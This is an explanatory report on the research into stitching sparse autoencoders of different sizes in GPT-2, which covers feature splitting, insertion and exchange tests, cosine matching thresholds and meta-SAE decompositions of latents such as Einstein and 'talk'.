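# "Stitching SAEs of different sizes" and feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

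## Sparse autoencoders and the question of dictionary size

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger model, usually a language model, as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow, train SAEs hoping that each dictionary entry will stand for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. They must choose the number of entries before training. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask trained dictionaries of many sizes on the same activations of the same model and asked what the larger ones learned that the smaller ones had not.

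They did the work in MATS, a training programme for new researchers, with Neel Nanda as their mentor, and Bussmann published the post on the AI Alignment Forum on 13 July 2024. On 24 August, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues published *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (2024), for which they trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues then turned the stitching experiments into a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, ICLR 2025) combined both lines of work and argued that SAEs do not recover one complete list of indivisible units.

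The July post calls a dictionary entry a "feature". This report calls it a "latent", as the later papers do, and uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not any latent matches it.

### Why researchers decompose activations

Individual neurons work badly as units for analyzing a neural network, although they are the obvious choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer who knows that this neuron fired learns very little about the input.

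One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and features rarely interfere if they rarely occur together. Sparsity also makes the features recoverable from the mixture. An activation vector with 768 numbers cannot in general determine the strengths of 50,000 features, but it may do so if only a few dozen are present.

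All this assumes that features are directions. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two versions of that assumption. The weak version is that many features are directions, which he thinks the evidence supports well. The strong version, which is much more speculative, is that directions account for more or less everything a network represents. Bricken and colleagues likewise left open whether a model is in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. This matters for dictionary size because if a model has a definite set of features, a large enough dictionary might list them all.

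### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be the activation vector at some site in the model. For most of the stitching experiments the model was GPT-2 small, and the site was the residual stream (the main channel that carries information from layer to layer) just before layer 8 of 12, where $x$ has 768 numbers. An SAE with $m$ latents first computes how strongly each latent fires:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i\big)$$

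This is the encoder. The vector $w_i$ and the number $b_i$ are learned, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero, so that most latents can stay silent. The decoder then adds up the directions of the latents that fired:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, a vector of length 1. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small on average:

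$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction of the model's activation, and the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the SAE's feature activations, favors reconstructions that use few features. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the L1 penalty relative to the squared error.

Without the penalty, a wide SAE can approximately copy its input, as *Methodological disaster zone*, an undated Stanford page, points out. With 1,536 latents, it could copy a 768-number vector exactly, without explaining anything about it, by using one latent for each coordinate's positive values and another for its negative values. Ideally the penalty would be the number of active latents, but that number has no useful gradient for training, so the L1 sum replaces it. However, the L1 sum shrinks activations that should be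 large, which makes the reconstruction worse. Without the rule that $d_i$ has length 1, the SAE could also reduce the penalty without changing its output by halving every activation and doubling the length of every $d_i$.

Three numbers describe a trained SAE. Its width, or dictionary size, is $m$. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Its MSE is the mean squared error between the activation and the reconstruction. L0 and MSE trade off against each other, because a smaller $\lambda$ buys a lower error with more active latents, so neither means much alone. Bussmann and Leask trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 with these results:

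| Width | L0 | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

All eight SAEs had the same sparsity coefficient. As width increases 128-fold, the MSE falls by 58 per cent, while L0 rises slightly and then stays near 43. The returns diminish, with the first doubling lowering the MSE by 0.50 and the last by 0.07. The language model's predictions also improve with SAE width when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. Setting the activation to zero damages those predictions. Using the narrowest SAE's reconstruction instead undoes 91.5 per cent of the damage, and using the widest's undoes 98.0 per cent. Wider dictionaries therefore describe the activations better, but these averages don't establish what the additional latents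 do.

To find out, one has to match latents across dictionaries. Bussmann and Leask used decoder cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The 768-latent and 1,536-latent SAEs each contain a latent for the word "with", and these latents have a similarity of 0.99. Nanda had proposed comparing decoders because encoder weights both detect a feature and avoid interference from others, whereas the decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues had instead compared the inputs on which latents fire, which takes much more computation. For pairs of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.5, the two measures agree well, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87.

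### Base64 and the chemical elements

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer model and saw related latents multiply as the dictionaries grew, which they called feature splitting. Their best-known example is base64, a scheme for writing binary data in 64 printable characters. The 512-latent dictionary has a single base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of such text. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, which together seem to fire on the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

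Two of the three latents were easy to interpret. One fires more on letters and another on digits. The digit latent also predicts that the next token will not be a digit, because the tokenizer would usually have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third latent looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it responds strongly to the string "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It fires on base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII text, and it was the only one of the three whose strongest examples contained stretches that decode to readable characters. Splitting can therefore reveal a distinction nobody had thought to look for, even when the finer latents fire on inputs that a broad latent already covered.

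Bricken and colleagues conjectured from such cases that there is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would find with an unlimited dictionary. A small dictionary would then summarise that set, with each latent covering a cluster of similar features, and choosing the "correct" size would matter less than it seems.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found that larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. It trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. To test for a concept, the researchers gave Sonnet a prompt that named it, took the five most active latents, had Sonnet write an explanation of each, and asked a human rater whether any explanation was specific to that concept. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had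 their own latent. Rarely mentioned ones did not, but the larger SAEs covered rarer elements than the smaller ones did. Cities, animals and foods followed the same pattern.

The relation was regular enough to support a rule of thumb. A dictionary has a 50 per cent chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which are those that ever fire in a large sample. The 34-million SAE had only about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need on the order of a billion live latents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even in the largest SAE the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them.

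Templeton and colleagues warn that a narrow dictionary may still represent a concept for which only a wider one has a latent, because several broader latents can pick it out jointly. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together suffice for New York City. A narrow SAE with no latent for a rare chemical element might therefore lose the element altogether, or might represent it through a combination of broader latents. Both effects seem to occur close together. A "San Francisco" latent in the 1-million SAE becomes two latents at 4 million and eleven at 34 million, while a nearby group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries has no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

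A wider dictionary can find new features or split old ones, and either can reduce the loss. An additional latent can lower the squared error by covering something the dictionary previously missed, or lower the sparsity penalty by expressing familiar information with fewer or weaker activations. Bussmann and Leask began from these two possibilities. Distinguishing them requires measuring reconstruction error, not just listing the latents.

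### Why the penalty favours combined latents

A latent that lowers the L1 penalty can combine two features instead of representing a finer part of one. Demian Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the penalty may push an SAE towards common combinations of features and away from the individual features researchers want. The usual illustration uses coloured shapes, an example that Thorpe devised in 1989 to compare coding schemes in neuroscience and that a note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread later borrowed.

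Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes by six perpendicular directions of length 1, and every input is one coloured shape. A blue square produces the activation

$$x = c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$$

A dictionary with one latent per colour and one per shape needs six latents. It reconstructs the blue square perfectly with two of them, each firing at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A dictionary with one latent for each of the nine combinations also reconstructs the blue square perfectly, using only its "blue square" latent. That latent's direction must have length 1, so it is $(c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$, and the latent has to fire at strength $\sqrt{2}$ to reproduce $x$. L0 therefore drops from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty drops from 2 to about 1.41.

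The encoder can implement this with weights of $\sqrt{2}\,(c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}})$ and a bias of $-\sqrt{2}$, which make the latent exactly $\sqrt{2}$ on a blue square and zero on the other eight inputs. The loss does not penalize the three additional latents, so the only obstacle is a dictionary too narrow to include them.

Real features vary in strength, which weakens the case for combining them in one latent. If the blue has strength $a$ and the square has strength $b$, the combined latent has a squared error of at least $(a-b)^2/2$, whereas separate latents still reconstruct the input exactly. Combining them then helps only if it reduces the sparsity penalty by more than that error. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024) tested this with two sets of two features in a two-dimensional model. When the paired strengths were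 always equal, most of the latents the SAEs learned were combinations, though the paper concedes that combinations may be the more natural description of such data. But when the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. When three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs recovered the separate features more often, but still not reliably.

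However, two sets of two is a special case: it has four features and four combinations, so combining them needs no additional width. Twenty colours and twenty shapes would need 40 separate latents or 400 combined ones, each of which would rarely be used. Anders and colleagues expect separate latents to be favoured when the sets are large. The toy models show that training can favour combined latents, but not how often it does so in a language model.

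Combined latents also make it hard to distinguish splitting from composing. The "blue square" direction has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, with both the "blue" and "square" latents of the narrow dictionary. Someone who started from "blue" would see it split into three coloured shapes, and someone who started from "square" would see that latent split too. Bricken and colleagues had found the same problem in their latents for mathematical and scientific prose, where refinement did not form a tree because latents merged as well as split. Bussmann and Leask count two latents as similar above a cut-off of 0.7, so an even blend of two latents from the narrow dictionary only just matches either one.

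## Moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes

Bussmann and Leask compared SAEs in pairs, one narrower and one wider, so a latent counts as new only relative to the narrower SAE in its pair. Most of their evidence comes from the eight GPT-2 SAEs. Joseph Bloom, a co-author of the later papers, seems to have trained them. A log under his username, *Jbloom's workspace*, lists eight runs whose widths match those of these SAEs, all on 300 million tokens of web text with the same learning rate and random seed. Anyone can browse the narrowest SAE's latents in Bloom's *Residual Feature Splitting 768*. Two other SAEs, with 8,192 and 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-410M, another small language model, gave similar results.

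### Finding the nearest latent

To look for a counterpart to a latent in the wider SAE, Bussmann and Leask computed its decoder cosine similarity with every latent in the narrower SAE and kept the largest value:

$$s_i = \max_j \cos\big(d_i^{\text{wide}},\, d_j^{\text{narrow}}\big)$$

The measure is not symmetric. Going from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one gives 1,536 values, and going the other way gives 768.

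Many latents in the wider SAE have a cosine similarity close to 1 with their nearest neighbour in the narrower one. The two "with" latents, at 0.99, fire strongly on the same word and raise the probability of similar next tokens. But there is also a long tail of poor matches. The wider SAE has a latent for "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the narrower one, a latent for "suggest", "note" and "report", has a similarity of only 0.35. The next closest are a latent for "surely" and "no doubt" and another for "protect" and "security", both at about 0.30. These values are well above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, but none of the three latents means "make sure".

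Several narrow latents might together reproduce a wide latent's direction, so a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that the narrower SAE is missing information. Bussmann and Leask therefore compared each SAE's error on inputs where the "make sure" latent fires with its error on inputs where it doesn't. The narrower SAE's MSE is 2.70 when the latent doesn't fire and 3.29 when it does, a rise of 0.59. The wider SAE's MSE rises by only 0.29. Inputs that activate the latent are apparently harder for both SAEs, but the increase in error is about twice as large for the one without it. The same pattern holds on average across all 657 wide latents whose closest match in the narrower SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or lower.

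### The insertion test

A more direct test is to add a latent from the wider SAE to the narrower one and measure the error again. The wider SAE's encoder computes the latent's activation $f$ on each input, and $f d$ is added to the narrower SAE's reconstruction, where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction. The latent needs no translation because both SAEs reconstruct activations in the same 768-dimensional space. Their learned offsets are also nearly interchangeable, since Leask and colleagues found cosine similarities of at least 0.997 between them.

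Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the residual, the part of the activation that the narrower SAE fails to reconstruct. Because $d$ has length 1, inserting the latent changes the squared error by

$$\lVert r - f d \rVert^2 - \lVert r \rVert^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(r \cdot d)$$

The MSE therefore falls only if the average of $f\,(r \cdot d)$ exceeds half the average of $f^2$. Let $r \cdot d = m f$, where $m$ is the fraction of the latent's contribution that the narrower SAE has not supplied. Adding the latent then changes the squared error by $f^2(1 - 2m)$. The error falls by $f^2$ if the whole contribution was missing, and rises by $f^2$ if none of it was, because the hybrid then adds the same contribution twice. A latent helps only if more than half of its contribution was missing on average, with each activation weighted by $f^2$.

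This makes the test stricter than a check for any new information. If 40 per cent of a latent's contribution is missing from the reconstruction, adding the latent at full strength raises the error, although adding it at 40 per cent strength would lower it.

Bussmann and Leask inserted each of the 1,536 latents into the 768-latent SAE, one at a time, and divided them at a cosine of 0.7:

| Nearest match in the 768-latent SAE | Lowers MSE | Raises MSE |
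|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

Novel latents are meant to carry information that the narrower SAE lacks, and reconstruction latents to restate information it already has. Cosine similarity predicts novel latents very well, since 96 per cent of the latents at or below the cut-off lower the MSE. It is much less reliable above the cut-off, where almost a third of the latents lower the MSE despite having a close match. The post says that adding a reconstruction latent increases the MSE, which is true of most of them but not of 281.

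The share of new latents also depends on the criterion. It is 43 per cent (657 of 1,536) by the cosine rule and 59 per cent (909) by the insertion test itself. The post's introduction gives a lower figure, about 35 per cent, and does not explain how it relates to these counts.

Inserting all 657 novel latents together cuts the MSE by almost 10 per cent, from 2.72 to roughly 2.45. The 1,536-latent SAE has an MSE of 2.22, so the novel latents close about half the gap. Their separate gains do not simply add up, because when two inserted latents fire together, the squared error also contains the term $2 f_i f_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$. This term is positive if their directions overlap, since both latents then correct the same part of the error. The joint reduction is good evidence that the narrower SAE's error comes partly from information it lacks, and not only from information it represents imprecisely.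 Leask and colleagues call the smaller SAEs incomplete for this reason.

### Exchanging latents

Adding a reconstruction latent to the narrower SAE usually duplicates something already there, so its counterpart should be removed at the same time. Bussmann and Leask build a graph that connects a narrow latent (the "parent") to a wide latent (the "child") when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.7. Each connected group is a possible exchange that removes all its parents from the narrower SAE and adds all its children.

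Latents have to be exchanged in groups because a child may have several parents. In the coloured-shapes example, "blue square" connects to both "blue" and "square", and "blue" connects to the other blue shapes. Following these connections puts all six separate latents and all nine combined ones in a single group. Groups in GPT-2 are often simpler. Bussmann reported in a comment that the 768-latent SAE has one weekday latent, which splits into latents for the individual days in the 49,152-latent SAE. The weekday latent's direction is close to the mean of the individual days' directions. The wider SAE also has latents that fire on several days, so this group contains more than the weekday latent and seven single-day latents.

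An exchange almost always lowers L0, but most exchanges raise the MSE slightly when made alone, which is why the post describes reconstruction latents as mainly serving the sparsity penalty. One can move gradually from one size of SAE to another by first adding the novel latents and then exchanging the groups. Leask and colleagues chained four such transitions, from 768 latents to 12,288. L0 rises as novel latents are added and falls as groups are exchanged, while the MSE falls on average in both phases.

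Together, the exchanges lower the error, even though most of them raise it when made alone. Once every group has been exchanged, the hybrid is essentially the wider SAE, apart from any narrow latents that never had a match, so for the first transition its MSE must end near 2.22. Adding the novel latents had brought the MSE down only to about 2.45, so the exchanges must together remove most of the remaining 0.23. Single exchanges probably raise the error because the wider SAE's latents were trained together and work less well when mixed with the narrower SAE's latents.

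This complicates the post's division of roles between latents. About half of the improvement in reconstruction between these two sizes comes from latents that already have a close match in the narrower SAE. These latents make the description sparser, but they also make it more accurate, so the term "reconstruction latent" is best read as describing similarity of direction.

### Frankenstein's SAE

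If novel latents lower the error, collecting only the novel latents from each size might give a better dictionary. Bussmann and Leask did this and called the result "Frankenstein's SAE". They started with the 768-latent SAE, added every latent from the 1,536-latent SAE whose cosine similarity to all the latents collected so far was below 0.7, and repeated this with each larger SAE in turn. The first step gives 768 + 657 = 1,425 latents. After the last step, they retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens and left the encoder directions unchanged.

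The retraining is necessary because "novel" latents may still have cosine similarities of up to 0.7 with each other. Combining latents from too many dictionary sizes makes their sum overshoot along the directions they share, which worsens reconstruction.

A Frankenstein SAE with 40,214 latents has a lower MSE than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. It does not save much training, since the seven SAEs that supply its parts have 97,536 latents between them. The larger difficulty is L0:

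| SAE | Latents | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Frankenstein | 1,425 | 53.1 |
| Ordinary | 1,536 | 39.5 |
| Frankenstein | 10,485 | 109.7 |
| Ordinary | 12,288 | 43.9 |

L0 grows because the procedure keeps adding latents without making the swaps that would reduce it. A commenter objected that MSE and L0 should be judged together, against the Pareto frontier, because a run that improves one and worsens the other is easy to misread. The post acknowledges that an ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have a lower MSE and a higher L0.

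Bussmann agreed that this was fair and said he did not necessarily think stitching was a great way to improve the trade-off, although tentative experiments suggested that a stitched SAE might be a good starting point for full retraining. But he doubted that low L0 should be a goal in itself, since researchers want it mainly as a proxy for interpretable latents, and stitching does not change how interpretable each latent is. The encoder directions stay the same, so the latents fire on the same examples as in their original SAEs. The decoder directions do change during retraining, but even a latent whose new direction had a cosine of only 0.73 with the old one still promoted largely the same next tokens.

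That answer works for individual latents, but someone explaining a particular activation has to read all the latents active on it, and 110 is many more than 44. The post also lacks an obvious control, an ordinary SAE of about 10,000 latents with the L1 penalty lowered until L0 reaches 110. Retraining gives the stitched SAE a further advantage, because fixing the encoder also fixes the L1 penalty, so the decoder can adapt to reconstruction alone. Bussmann and Leask say they are unsure how to interpret the result, and the lower MSE is weak evidence that stitching makes better dictionaries.

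*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the combination of SAEs more formally. It shows that combining the reconstructions of several SAEs is equivalent to combining their dictionaries, and applies two standard methods, bagging and boosting. Bagging combines separately trained SAEs, while boosting trains each new SAE on the residual left by the earlier ones. Boosting therefore needs no cosine cut-off to decide what is new.

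### What a cosine of 0.7 can establish

Everything above depends on the matching rule, whose 0.7 threshold Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because most latents switch from lowering the MSE to raising it at about that point, and they note that it is close to $1/\sqrt{2}$.

A simple case explains why the switch might come there. Suppose that only one narrow latent is relevant, that its direction $p$ has a cosine of $c$ with $d$, and that it reproduces exactly the part of $f d$ that lies along $p$. The residual is then $f(d - c\,p)$, the missing fraction is $1 - c^2$, and inserting the wide latent changes the squared error by

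$$f^2\,(2c^2 - 1)$$

This is negative exactly when $c$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707.

The break-even cosine is lower when more than one narrow latent is relevant. If $k$ perpendicular narrow latents each have a cosine of $c$ with $d$, together they can reproduce a fraction $kc^2$ of it. The break-even point is then $c = 1/\sqrt{2k}$, which is 0.5 for two latents and 0.41 for three.

Leask and colleagues found a lower threshold when they repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B. They used two layer 12 SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, from Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The insertion effect changed sign at a maximum cosine of about 0.4. With that threshold they could again move smoothly between the two sizes, so the method also works outside GPT-2 and on SAEs they did not train. They do not explain why the threshold was lower. Narrow latents acting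 together, as in the calculation above, would lower it, but differences in how the SAEs were trained might too. In either case, the threshold has to be fitted to each pair of SAEs using the same effect it is supposed to predict, and the proportions of novel latents in different models are not comparable.

Even a threshold that suits the pair can misclassify latents that combine several directions. An equal blend of two perpendicular directions, such as "blue square", just passes as a reconstruction latent. An equal blend of three has a cosine of only 0.577 with each, so it counts as novel even if the narrower dictionary already contains all three. The insertion test can detect this mistake, because adding a blend that the narrower SAE already reconstructs raises the error. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised the error, so pure recombinations are rare among this pair's novel latents. Many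 of the other 628 may still be partly recombination, with somewhat less than half of their contribution already present in the narrower SAE.

There is also the matter of whether similar directions mean similar latents. Leask and colleagues relied on the close relation they had measured between decoder similarity and activation similarity, but that measurement covers cosines above 0.5 in the 768 and 1,536 pair. It does not reach down to the Gemma threshold, and the relation need not hold elsewhere. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that in general neither similarity constrains the other. They define activation similarity as

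$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

which is 0 if two latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional.

Two small examples are enough for the proof. In the first, the model's activation always lies along one direction, with varying strength. One latent reproduces it when the strength is at most 2, and another does so when the strength is above 2. The reconstruction is perfect and the decoder directions are identical, but the latents never fire together. In the second, the activation always contains two perpendicular directions in equal strength, and each has its own latent. The reconstruction is again perfect, and the latents always fire together although their decoder cosine is 0.

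These are extreme cases, but splitting resembles the first one. If a parent splits into children that keep its direction and divide up its inputs, a child that accounts for a quarter of the parent's energy (its mean squared activation) has a decoder cosine of 1 with the parent but an activation similarity of only 0.5. Decoder similarity is therefore better than activation similarity for finding such families, but it is less reliable for predicting what latents do in the model. Suvorikova and colleagues also show that two latents with almost parallel directions can push the model's output in opposite ways if the later layers ignore the component that the directions share. This weakens the argument that decoders should be compared because they determine a latent's downstream effect.

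The choice of similarity measure can greatly affect how many latents match. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs with 64 latents each on a tiny story-writing model, using different random seeds. At a cut-off of 0.7, about 1 per cent of latents had a match in another SAE by decoder similarity, compared with 29 to 31 per cent by activation similarity. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although dictionaries this small may not behave like those of GPT-2.

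In place of a nearest neighbour and a cut-off, they propose optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving mass from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Each latent in the first SAE starts with a mass $a_j$, its share of that SAE's total energy, and each latent in the second must receive a mass $b_k$, defined in the same way. Moving mass between dissimilar latents costs more. The plan $P$ sets how much goes from each $j$ to each $k$:

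$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\, \cdot 2(1 - \rho_{jk}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \quad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k$$

In practice they add a term that spreads the mass out a little, which makes the solution unique. Two latents can then match partially. When a parent splits cleanly, the plan divides its mass among the children in proportion to their energy. In a comparison of two 64-latent SAEs, a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" sends 99 per cent of its mass to a single latent in the other dictionary, but that mass is only 55 per cent of the recipient's total. A yes-or-no matching rule would hide this asymmetry.

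For stitching, the method's drawback is that it must transport all the mass, so a latent with no counterpart still receives partners, and only the high transport cost shows that they are poor matches. Suvorikova and colleagues tested the method on SAEs of equal width with different seeds, but have not yet tried it on a narrow and a wide dictionary.

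## Breaking latents into parts: meta-SAEs and the claim about canonical units

Leask and colleagues suspected that some latents in a wide SAE were combinations, because each closely matched several latents in a narrow one. Bussmann and colleagues looked for the parts directly by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. They called the second SAE a meta-SAE and its latents meta-latents.

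### Training an SAE on another SAE's decoder

A meta-SAE never sees text or activations. Its training data are the decoder directions of a finished SAE, in this case the 49,152 directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs from the stitching experiments. It reconstructs each direction $d_i$ as

$$\hat{d}_i = c + \sum_{k=1}^{2304} g_k(d_i)\, u_k$$

where $u_k$ is the direction of meta-latent $k$, $g_k(d_i)$ is how strongly it fires on latent $i$, and $c$ is a learned offset. With only 2,304 meta-latents, the meta-SAE cannot give each latent its own entry and has to find directions that many latents share. Its sparsity comes from a rule called BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty. In a batch of $B$ directions, the rule keeps the $4B$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a latent has four meta-latents on average but may have one or six.

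When latent $i$ fires at strength $f_i$, it adds $f_i d_i$ to the reconstruction. This adds roughly $f_i\, g_k(d_i)$ of each meta-latent $k$'s direction, always in the same proportions. Bussmann and colleagues expect latents to combine features in this way wherever one thing always entails others, as Albert Einstein entails physics and Germanness, because representing them all with a single latent is the sparsest solution.

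The data set is tiny by the standards of SAE training, so the meta-SAE passes over it many times. It makes about 667 passes according to the post (2,000 batches of 16,384 directions) and 2,000 according to the ICLR paper. Leask and colleagues report that the trained meta-SAE explains 55.47 per cent of the variance of the decoder directions, so its decompositions miss almost half of the variation between latents.

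### Einstein, "talk" and the weekdays

The post's main example is a latent that fires on references to Einstein. Bussmann and colleagues list its six meta-latents, and also the six latents of the 3,072-latent SAE whose directions are closest to it. Each list has its own ranking, so the rows are not pairs:

| Meta-latent | Strength | Latent in the 3,072-latent SAE | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Economics, mathematics or physics | 0.39 |
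| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 |

Most of the meta-latents describe Einstein, but one describes how his name is spelled. The physics meta-latent is also a slightly poor match, because it concerns electricity and energy rather than relativity or quantum mechanics, which are rarer topics in text. The six meta-latents together don't fully reconstruct the latent. If their directions were perpendicular and of length 1, they would account for only about 37 per cent of its squared length.

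The nearest neighbours within the 49,152-latent SAE are less useful as parts. They include a latent for Edison (0.47), a person similar to Einstein rather than a property of him.

The other published examples vary in quality, and the selection is slightly cherry-picked, according to the post. A rugby latent breaks into meta-latents for sports, words starting with "R", Ireland, sports leagues and activities. The meta-latents for a latent about democratic principles and social equality include "themes of personal development" and "conjunctions of phrases related to emotions", which explain less. The most common meta-latent fires on 2 per cent of all latents and has no clear meaning.

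Meta-latents can also show what happens when a latent splits. For this, Bussmann and colleagues trained a separate meta-SAE on the decoders of all eight GPT-2 SAEs together. The 24,576-latent SAE has a latent for the word "talk" with just one meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the 49,152-latent SAE it splits into seven, and these are six of them:

| Latent | Meta-latents besides "talking/speaking" |
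|---|---|
| "talk" | None |
| "talk" as a noun | Verbs used as nouns; conversation, discussion or interview |
| "talk" as the first word of a sentence | Imperative verbs |
| "talk" in the future ("let's talk about") | "let's" or "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "talking" as an adjective ("talking point") | Verbs used as adjectives; explicit language |
| "talking" or "chatting" | Conversation, discussion or interview |

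Each child keeps the parent's meta-latent, and most add a grammatical or topical element. On this account, splitting and combining are the same process. "Talk" splits because the wider dictionary has room to combine it with "imperative verb", "let's" and so on.

However, this tidy result is partly due to the makeup of the joint training set. Directions close to those of the narrow SAEs recur at several sizes, so the set contains them many times, and the meta-SAE benefits from giving each its own meta-latent. Bussmann and colleagues suggest this explanation and note that latents from the narrower SAEs have fewer meta-latents on average.

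The weekday latent behaves similarly, although the evidence comes from decoder geometry, not a meta-SAE. Its direction lies near the mean of the single-day directions, so each day's direction can be written as a shared weekday part plus a difference. A companion post of August 2024, *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, identifies ten weekday latents in the largest SAE. Seven fire on one day each, and the other three still fire on all seven, so the general concept remains alongside the specific ones. Latents for calendar years are less orderly, since only the largest SAEs have more than a few for single years, and most cover ranges or patterns such as the start and end of decades.

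Earlier work had found that weekday activations form a circle in their top two principal components, the directions along which they vary most. A commenter on the Bussmann and Leask post therefore predicted that the weekday latent would split first into three latents, enough to span a plane, and only later into seven. Bussmann replied that this was not quite what they saw, because the three intermediate points in his plot were latents that fire on several days. The circle is still a problem for anyone seeking indivisible units, because weekdays can reasonably be described as seven separate concepts or as one concept with a position on a circle, and neither description is obviously more basic.

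### Testing the decompositions

Leask and colleagues tested whether the meta-latents describe the latents they are supposed to compose. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first wrote an explanation of each SAE latent from text that activates it, then an explanation of each meta-latent from the SAE latents on which it fires. Given only the explanations of one latent's meta-latents, the model was asked to pick that latent's explanation from five options. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

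The test is fairly easy because the four wrong answers described random latents. "Science, famous, German" is enough to distinguish the Einstein latent from one for rugby or "make sure", but GPT-4o-mini did not have to distinguish it from one for Edison. The test also leaks slightly, since the explanation of each meta-latent draws on the latent that GPT-4o-mini must later identify. A meta-latent fires on about 85 latents on average, so the leak probably matters little except for meta-latents that fire rarely. The result shows that the decompositions are about the right subject, but it is weaker evidence that they identify the right parts.

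To test whether meta-latents differ from the latents of narrower SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest latent direction from the four narrowest SAEs (768 to 6,144 latents) and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder. Reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many meta-latents also have no match above 0.7 cosine similarity in the 49,152-latent SAE but do have one in the 3,072-latent SAE. These results are good evidence that latents in wide SAEs can largely be described using latents from narrow ones.

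It also means that meta-SAEs may not be needed for this. One author expected that sparse linear regression on a narrower SAE's decoder would give many of the same results, but had not checked. Meta-SAEs take less compute to train than another SAE, but many researchers already have a narrow one. The two methods do, however, group latents differently. Bussmann and colleagues linked latents in the wide SAE that shared a meta-latent, and separately linked those close to the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. Only 29 per cent of the links coincided.

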